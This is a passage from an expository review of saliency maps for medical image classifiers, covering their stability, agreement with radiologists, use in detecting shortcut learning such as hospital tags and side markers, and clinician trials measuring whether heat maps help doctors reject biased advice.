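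The researchers then trained Inception v3 a second time on each dataset and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-rays. The networks were about equally accurate, but their maps often differed. On pneumothorax, the average similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, and only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5, the researchers' minimum. Two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976. When the second network had a different design, DenseNet-121, no method reached 0.5. The maps agreed better on pneumonia, where XRAI's 0.836 exceeded the 0.802 of two RetinaNets, and Grad-CAM passed the minimum whether the second network was Inception v3 or DenseNet-121. If a hospital retrains its classifier, the heat map for an old X-ray may therefore highlight a different area even though the diagnosis hasn't changed.

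Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different cues, and faithful maps should then differ, so a difference like this isn't necessarily a flaw in the saliency method. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match, but they consider some stability desirable. But stability can also be a bad sign. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps for a trained network were more similar to those for a random network (0.814) than to those for a second trained network (0.643). This is probably because XRAI takes the borders of its regions from the image, so the borders stay the same whatever the network has learned. They also follow the anatomy, which helps the map fit a radiologist's outline.

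### Radiologists as a benchmark

A U-Net is a demanding standard because it learns from thousands of outlines. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with people instead. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and their outlines served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two became the human benchmark. Radiologists often disagree about where a hazy patch ends, so even this benchmark was far from perfect.

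The researchers tested seven saliency methods on classifiers trained with CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Their main measure was intersection over union, or IoU. If $A$ is the area the map highlights and $B$ is the area inside the outline,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the outline is a square 10 pixels wide, and the map highlights a square of the same size that is 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low. The squares share $7 \times 7 = 49$ pixels and together cover $100 + 100 - 49 = 151$, so the IoU is 0.32. If both squares are 40 pixels wide, the same error gives an IoU of $1369/1831$, or 0.75. The same error can therefore lower the score much more for a small nodule than for an enlarged heart. The second measure, hit rate, is the share of X-rays on which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. It is less sensitive to such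 errors. If that pixel is at the centre of the highlighted square, both examples count as hits.

Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 classifier was generally the best combination. Across the ten findings, its average IoU was still 24.0% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% below. (These percentages come from the preprint. The published paper's abstract gives the same conclusions without figures.) The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate. It was also wider for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. For both measures, the researchers counted only X-rays where both the map and the radiologists had marked the finding, so the averages leave out findings that the classifier missed.

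Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). On consolidation, its score was more than double theirs. But it did not beat them on hit rate for any finding. Consolidation often has vague edges, so perhaps a large smooth patch overlapped better with the outlines drawn by one pair of radiologists than other radiologists' outlines did. If so, the result reflects disagreement among radiologists more than Grad-CAM's ability to locate consolidation.

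The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is the most puzzling. The classifier detected them very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, meaning that 96.9% of the time it scored a random X-ray with a device higher than a random one without. Yet Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163, and its highest-scoring pixel landed on a device only 35.5% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists. So a classifier's accuracy can't be used to predict whether its map will be in the right place.

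Saporta and colleagues suggest that coarse maps are part of the problem, since Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. This would explain the trouble with thin tubes and small lesions. But a finer grid may not be enough. *AtomEx* (2026), which presents a different way of explaining image classifiers, tried a 56-by-56 grid on the same kind of outlines. The IoU for fluid around the lung was 0.228 with the finer grid and 0.236 with the usual one.

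Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped better with the outlines when the classifier was more confident, and suggest that heat maps may be safer in those cases. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off. A real finding with a low probability automatically got an IoU of zero, which by itself produces some of the correlation. When they used hit rate on correctly detected findings, where this doesn't happen, the correlation appeared for only four of the ten findings.

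### What a misplaced map could mean

Saporta and colleagues concede that it is difficult or impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the network, the saliency method or both are at fault. A hospital that blames the network when the method is at fault may discard a good classifier.

Arun and colleagues give an example where the network would cause the bad score. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, and much of the tube can lie outside the outlined air. If the classifier has learned to rely on the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and score badly. Something similar could explain the result for support devices. The radiologists were told to outline the devices but ignore the wires and stickers of heart monitors. A classifier might use those wires as a sign that the patient has other equipment, and a map that highlighted them would count as a miss.

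A good match doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, as the average mask shows. In Zhang, Chao and colleagues' *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, small changes to X-rays reduced a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map. A map that matched the outline before such a change would match it equally well afterwards.

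Agreement with experts measures whether a network and a saliency method, used together, can locate the disease, which matters to a radiologist who uses the map to find it. But to test whether the map faithfully shows what the network relied on, researchers have to change the image and see whether the network's answer changes.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark of chest X-ray questions for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. They asked six models whether a particular finding was present and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They then edited the images and kept a question only if the model changed its answer when the finding was removed from the area that experts had marked, and gave the same answer when the rest of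 the image was edited. These checks are good evidence that the marked area drove the model's answers to the remaining questions, so a heat map that misses that area can't be defended as showing what the model used.

Only 2.3% of questions passed this process for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and 4.9% for a version trained on medical data. Some of the others failed because the model was wrong, or perhaps because the edit was imperfect. Still, these low rates suggest that researchers should be slow to assume that a model uses the area an expert has outlined.

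Even on these questions, none of the 11 existing attribution methods was reliable. Grad-CAM's average IoU was between 9% and 34% on the three source datasets. Gradient-weighted attention scored higher on two of them, but only because it highlighted far too much. On the dataset where it did worst, it covered the whole marked area, but only 7.7% of what it highlighted was inside that area. Such a map can still get a higher IoU than maps that are small or misplaced. *AtomEx* avoids this problem by making every method highlight the same number of pixels.

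Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the region that affects the answer most. It had the highest IoU on all three datasets, at 54%, 15% and 33%. Its list of regions comes from the dataset where it scored 54%, which may have helped it there.

Covering parts of the image can also show whether a misplaced map is the model's fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered X-rays with a grey patch, one position at a time, and recorded how much each patch changed a vision-language model's answer. They compared these measurements with the model's attention weights and with radiologists' boxes. For MedGemma, a medical model, 14.8% of the measured influence lay inside the boxes but only 8.7% of the attention did, so the attention map made the model look worse than it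 was. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, 3.1% of the influence and 19.8% of the attention lay inside the boxes, so its map made it look much better than it was. Comparing only the attention maps with the boxes would have wrongly ranked Qwen3-VL above MedGemma.

These numbers depend on how the models react to grey patches, which don't occur in real X-rays, and the researchers used a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL. Their comparison with outlines alone was less informative. On CheXlocalize, a set of outlines published by Saporta and colleagues, no map for a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total score inside the outline. But Grad-CAM on an ordinary chest X-ray classifier had only about 21%, and Sadanandan and Behzadan treat it as a success because it clearly beat shuffled controls.

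A hospital also can't safely pick a method just because it came first in someone else's comparison. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods on photographs and ten sets of small medical images, using measures that don't need outlines. With a ResNet-50 network, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on photographs to 7.78 on CT scans. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, Grad-CAM came first on both.

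### Training a network to find the disease

If a hospital mainly wants to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate it. Their U-Net and RetinaNet located disease far better than most of the heat maps, and were also good at diagnosis. The researchers averaged the non-zero pixels in the U-Net's outline to get a single score for pneumothorax. That score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.893, compared with 0.889 for the Inception v3 classifier and 0.909 for DenseNet-121. On pneumonia, RetinaNet reached 0.949, compared with 0.936 for Inception v3 and 0.927 for DenseNet-121.

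The U-Net calculates its diagnosis from its outline, so the two always correspond, whereas a classifier's heat map may not match its diagnosis. A doctor can see exactly which pixels produced the U-Net's score, though not why the network marked them. The main drawback is that experts have to outline the disease on thousands of X-rays before training can start. If a hospital keeps its existing classifier and runs a U-Net beside it, as some may be tempted to, the outline will show where the U-Net finds disease but won't explain the classifier's answer.

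## Searching for shortcuts in medical image classifiers

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can look accurate at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail at another. Heat maps seem well suited to finding shortcuts because they can highlight parts of an image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a hospital tag. They have pointed to likely shortcuts in several medical classifiers, but the maps alone were not enough to confirm them.

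### Shortcuts that heat maps pointed to

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.861. A classifier trained on both collections reached 0.931 on a mixed test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Much of the higher score therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

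To see how a network could do that, the researchers trained another one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the image and the metal tokens that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps explain only this network, so they show that the pneumonia classifier could have used the same cue, but not that it did.

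An experiment without heat maps gave evidence that the classifier used differences between hospitals to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, all with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana.

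In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) computed saliency maps for their COVID-19 classifier. Like many teams early in the pandemic, they took all their positive X-rays from one source, a collection of journal figures and web images, and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. They used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many real X-rays as baselines instead of using one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

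The researchers then tested what the maps had suggested. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimated odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold (a change of 13.85 in log odds), and the positive patient's odds fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's score as much as the marker had, and only four raised the negative patient's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds sharply. Few people would have thought of testing the shoulders without a map, and suggesting what to test is probably the best use for one.

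The classifier also lost about half its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Such a drop is a useful warning sign, but DeGrave and colleagues caution that a classifier can perform well on X-rays from other hospitals while still using shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, about as well in new hospitals as in the old ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of hospitals, the shortcut will keep working.

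In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles and examined some of them with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. One network classified a melanoma as a mole with 99.6% confidence, and its saliency maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a spurious correlation. They may well be right, but they judged this by eye and didn't report testing whether brightening or cropping the corners changed the classification.

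The choice of method also affects what a reader can notice. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps for the same classifier also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, which someone with only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed.

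A person can recognize a side marker once a heat map has pointed to it, but a heat map is little help in explaining how a network recognizes race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can recognize a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, with what *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* calls "astonishing accuracy". Human experts can't perceive the signals involved, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Even if a heat map highlights one region, a radiologist who looks there will see nothing that indicates race, and so won't learn how the network recognizes it.

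### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In all these cases, researchers had to work out afterwards whether the maps were right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted the shortcuts themselves. They asked whether explanations would reveal the problem to an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

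They used X-rays of children's hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty.

A network won't necessarily learn a cue just because it is there, so the researchers measured how far each model relied on it. Their spurious score is

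$$\Pr\big[\,f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\,\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the class the model gives to an image without the cue, $x+c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty group. The score is 0.9. The researchers called a model flawed if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

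They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. Three measures, all based on SSIM, compare the maps:

- The known-signal measure compares a flawed model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from a flawed and a normal model for images without the tag. A high value means that nothing in the maps would alert an engineer who has only such images.
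- The false-alarm measure compares maps from the two models for tagged images. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map. High values mean that the map points to the tag even when the model ignores it.

These are the results for bone age:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (tag) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
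| Cause for concern (tag) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (tag) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map (tag) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known signal (blur) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomization tests, did best. But the maps still resembled the ideal map when the model didn't use the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On dog breeds, plain gradients matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). So an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model uses it.

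The false alarms aren't surprising, because Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation tend to highlight bright letters with sharp edges. But SSIM may exaggerate both the false alarms and the successes, because two maps that are dark almost everywhere will match across the dark area whatever they highlight.

Blur was much harder to find, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.21, but this result is uncertain. An appendix to the paper lists figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model under a label that seems to describe the same comparison, with no explanation for the difference.

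Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods other than heat maps. In one, concept activation (TCAV), a user collects example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction in the network's activations, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises a class's score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

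The other method, influence functions, ranks training images by how much each one affected the model's error on a given test image. For a flawed model and a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images also had the tag. Again, the user has to pick a tagged image first.

Some software proposes concepts by itself, but the first step of one such method, ACE, did poorly when the researchers tried it. That step cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

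200 people rated dog-breed models on a scale from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
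| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. That is fair if a method works only when it leads people to reject the model. But people without a warning rated the flawed model one point lower when they had an explanation, which the paper marks as a statistically significant difference. Those with influence functions rated the normal model just as low, so their doubts had little to do with the flaw. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model lower than the normal one. They seem to have noticed something, but a rating of 3 out of 5 is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a dangerous model.

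### Does an unknown shortcut leave a trace?

The cause-for-concern measure is weaker evidence than the ratings. For three of the four methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39 on bone age, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. So maps from flawed and normal models looked different, even on images without a tag. One could take this as good news, since an engineer would need to notice such a difference.

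But two normal models might differ just as much. When Arun and colleagues retrained their pneumothorax classifier, the SmoothGrad maps from the two models matched even less well. Young and colleagues also saw maps vary among three skin-lesion networks with identical AUCs. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each type but didn't report how similar the normal models' maps were to each other. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 0.37 reflects the shortcut or the randomness of training. An engineer with only one model also has no normal model to compare it with.

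Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, addressed the problem of randomness by training many more models. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks to recognize simple shapes, starting each from different random weights. They then trained a detector to tell from an explanation whether the network it explained was flawed. They used 70 networks of each type to train the detector and the remaining 30 to test it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

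With maps from Integrated Gradients, the detector's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and at least 0.98 on images of three-dimensional scenes. On the scenes, it was almost as accurate for images that didn't contain the cue and came from classes that had never had it. The researchers saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could have used.

The normal networks also differed from each other at random, so the detector must have found something beyond retraining noise. Unknown shortcuts can therefore leave a trace in heat maps, at least on toy images. SSIM is a poor way to look for it, because maps from flawed and normal networks had SSIM scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the three-dimensional scenes, high enough to suggest that there was no trace.

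The word "unknown" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result, however, because the detector had learned from labelled examples of networks with exactly the same shortcut. A hospital with one classifier and no suspected shortcut can't train such a detector. A fairer test would train the detector on networks that rely on tags and stripes, for instance, and then check whether it recognizes a network that relies on blur. So far, Cardozo and colleagues have shown that the maps contain useful information, but not that anyone can extract it without already knowing the shortcut.

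### Cues without a location

Some shortcuts would be hard to find even with a perfect saliency method, because a heat map can only show where a cue is. Suppose a classifier looks at nothing but the average brightness of an X-ray, perhaps because one hospital's scanner makes lighter images. With $N$ pixels and a weight $w$, its score is

$$S(x) = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w}{N}$$

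The gradient is the same at every pixel, so the map is all one colour. The map is correct, but the reader learns almost nothing from it.

Gradient times input is worse, because it produces a scaled copy of the image. Take a four-pixel image with values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and let $w$ be 10. The score is 5 and each gradient is 2.5, so the attributions are 0.5, 2, 1 and 1.5. These add up to the score, as they should, but they are just the pixel values multiplied by 2.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, as it did for the two-pixel model. On a chest X-ray, the map would highlight the bones and heart, and the network would seem to be using the anatomy.

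Changing the image reveals this classifier's shortcut. Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises its score from 5 to 6, although the patient is the same.

Real X-rays contain cues of this sort. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on the test set. The emergency department's scanners stored images with the colours inverted, so that air looked white, and added distinctive text. The researchers only discovered this by going through the images by hand. Their network for identifying hospitals could also use cues from all over the image. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in its final grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, though some of these regions may have picked up a token from nearby. Blur is also spread out, with no single spot that stands out, because it depends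 on how neighbouring pixels differ across the whole background.

### Other ways to find a shortcut

If researchers already suspect a cue, they can compare the classifier's performance with and without it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) did this for chest drains in X-rays of patients with pneumothorax. The classifier had an AUC of 0.85 when all the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from another collection, the AUC fell further, from 0.81 to 0.66. This matters in practice because the patients without a drain are the ones who still need treatment.

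A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the drain, since doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see. The test also included no healthy X-rays with a drain. Adding patients who have a drain but no longer have a pneumothorax would help, because a classifier that relies on drains should wrongly flag them. The drains have to be labeled too, and in this study two data science students did that after teaching themselves what drains look like.

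Masking requires less foresight, because researchers only need to know where the disease should be. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) removed either the lungs or everything except the lungs from chest X-rays. For all five conditions they studied, classifiers trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart can remain visible when the lungs are removed, but the pneumonia result is harder to explain this way. Classifiers trained and tested on X-rays with a whole box around the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so the remaining pixels must have contained information beyond those three variables.

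The same test can also produce a reassuring result. When Sourget and colleagues applied it to photographs of the eye, glaucoma classifiers did best when trained and tested on only the optic disc, where doctors look, and performed close to chance without it. But a low score may partly reflect how unnatural masked images are. Masking also can't identify which cue a classifier uses. If the cue is overall brightness, for example, some of it remains in the rest of the image.

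Image generators can make more natural changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a real X-ray from a short written prompt. The result is called a counterfactual image because it shows how the same patient's X-ray might have looked if one thing had been different. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic. When the researchers added one disease at a time to normal X-rays, all four classifiers they tested also raised their predictions for unrelated diseases. The classifiers seem to have learned that a patient with one disease probably has several, which is often true but doesn't justify reporting a disease that the X-ray doesn't show.

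The edits often changed more than the prompt asked for, however. An enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of X-rays for most of the other prompts, and in 92% when the prompt was for fluid in the lungs. If the heart does look enlarged in the edited image, a classifier is correct to label it enlarged. Cooke and colleagues also accept that the edits may leave traces that classifiers can detect but people can't. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

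Still, training a classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays largely eliminated these errors and improved its AUC for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals. However, each edited X-ray had only one added disease, and the classifier began to underestimate the second disease when a patient had two.

DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse, without specifying what it should change. The generator altered the lungs, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the image borders. This method gives researchers a list of possible shortcuts that they didn't have to think of themselves. These are differences between the two collections of images, though, so researchers still have to check which ones the classifier uses.

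Heat maps may also work better in bulk than one at a time. OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues propose, divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their average attribution across a whole dataset. It does this for three models. One is the model under test, another predicts a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex, and the third is a reference model for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. If $R^T$, $R^A$ and $R^B$ are the rankings for the tested, attribute and reference models, the main measure is the partial correlation

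$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(R^T - \hat{R}^T,\; R^A - \hat{R}^A\big)$$

where $\hat{R}^T$ and $\hat{R}^A$ are the ranks that one would predict from $R^B$. A high value means that the tested model and the sex classifier favour the same regions for reasons that the disease itself doesn't explain.

In one experiment, almost all the women in the training set had fluid around the lungs and almost none of the men did. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The results were also stable when they retrained the models on photographs of faces, which is encouraging given how much individual maps can change.

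Even OSCAR has trouble with diffuse cues. On the photographs of faces, where cues to gender are concentrated in areas such as the lower face, reducing the influence of the suspicious regions raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, where cues to sex were spread across the image, the same treatment raised that accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and it made another network slightly worse. OSCAR also needs a label for the attribute, so it can test whether a classifier relies on sex but won't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought to label, such as a hospital tag. Its results can only be as good as the saliency maps it uses, which in these experiments came mostly from Grad-CAM.

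The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that hospitals should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. An explanation added afterwards can't match a complicated model everywhere unless it is identical to the model, and it may mislead where it doesn't match. The experiments with tags support this concern, since the maps highlighted a cue that the normal models didn't use, but they don't show that all added explanations are equally bad. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP instead of Grad-CAM because Sun and colleagues had found in 2023 that it works better on medical images with shortcuts.

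Building an interpretable model for images is also difficult, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. One solution is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts findings that doctors have names for, such as consolidation, and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor can follow the second step completely, but the first is still an ordinary neural network, and it could learn to predict consolidation whenever it detects a particular hospital's tag.

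## Explanations shown to clinicians, from heat maps to written reasoning

A heat map that reveals a shortcut protects patients only if the clinician notices the problem and rejects the classifier's advice. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians the advice alone and others the advice with an explanation, making the advice wrong in some cases, and counting the correct diagnoses. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly.

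### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large trial of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician was asked to review nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

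The first two cases came without AI and provided the baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heat maps. (In the ninth case, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.)

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

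| Advice | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have made performance slightly worse, or they may have prevented nearly two thirds of the drop caused by the biased models, so the trial neither showed a protective effect nor ruled one out. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the biased models would still have lowered clinicians' performance by about four points.

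Without heat maps, most of the damage came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. Heat maps did little to prevent this.

These heat maps did highlight the suspicious cue, which was the standard for saliency methods in the tests on planted tags and stripes. But to use a red patch over a bone, a clinician has to realize that thin bones suggest old age, guess that the model has learned to associate age with pneumonia, and decide to discount its prediction. People who judged flawed dog-breed classifiers had similar trouble unless they had both a warning and a concept-based explanation.

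The trial took place online, with clinicians who were younger than average and were not treating real patients. Clinicians in a hospital might check more carefully, or they might be busier and check less.

### What heat maps add to a prediction

When a model is usually right, its prediction alone can improve a doctor's accuracy. Comparing doctors who work without AI to doctors who see both a prediction and a heat map therefore can't show how much the heat map contributed. Two studies measured the effect of the prediction separately from the effect of adding a heat map.

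Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The model was 88.0% accurate, so a neurosurgeon who copied its answers could have expected to do about as well as the neurosurgeons did with its help.

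A poor choice of saliency method is unlikely to explain the result, because Jin and Fatehi describe selecting SmoothGrad from 16 candidates for how truthfully it explained the model. The heat maps also seem to have changed few readings. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues report in their 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, that 31% of the changes the heat maps prompted were wrong. If the other 69% were corrections, a net gain of 0.8 points over 875 readings implies only about 20 changes.

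Rory Sayres and colleagues at Google found a similar result with photographs of the retina. Eye doctors looked for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and some of them saw heat maps made with Integrated Gradients. According to Ophthalmology 360, doctors caught 79% of cases of moderate or worse disease unaided, 88% with the model's grades, and 89% with both grades and heat maps, so nearly all the improvement came with the grades.

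*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) presents the study as evidence that explanations make doctors more accurate and confident, but it counts the model's grades as part of the explanation. That may be reasonable, because the grades include a score for each level of severity. In one example, the model favoured "no disease" but gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw these scores correctly chose "moderate", while two of the three who worked unaided chose "no disease". In that case doctors could tell from the scores that the model might be wrong, which they have rarely been able to do with heat maps.

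The kind of explanation can matter more when it is compared with a worse explanation. A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI, which was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the supposed evidence, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

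| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice was right, a statistically significant gain, and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. The loss was not significant, but the study had too few wrong cases to detect a modest effect. If we take both numbers at face value, boxes improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But a hospital may care more about the extra mistakes when the AI is wrong than about average accuracy.

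Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The physicians didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the effect.

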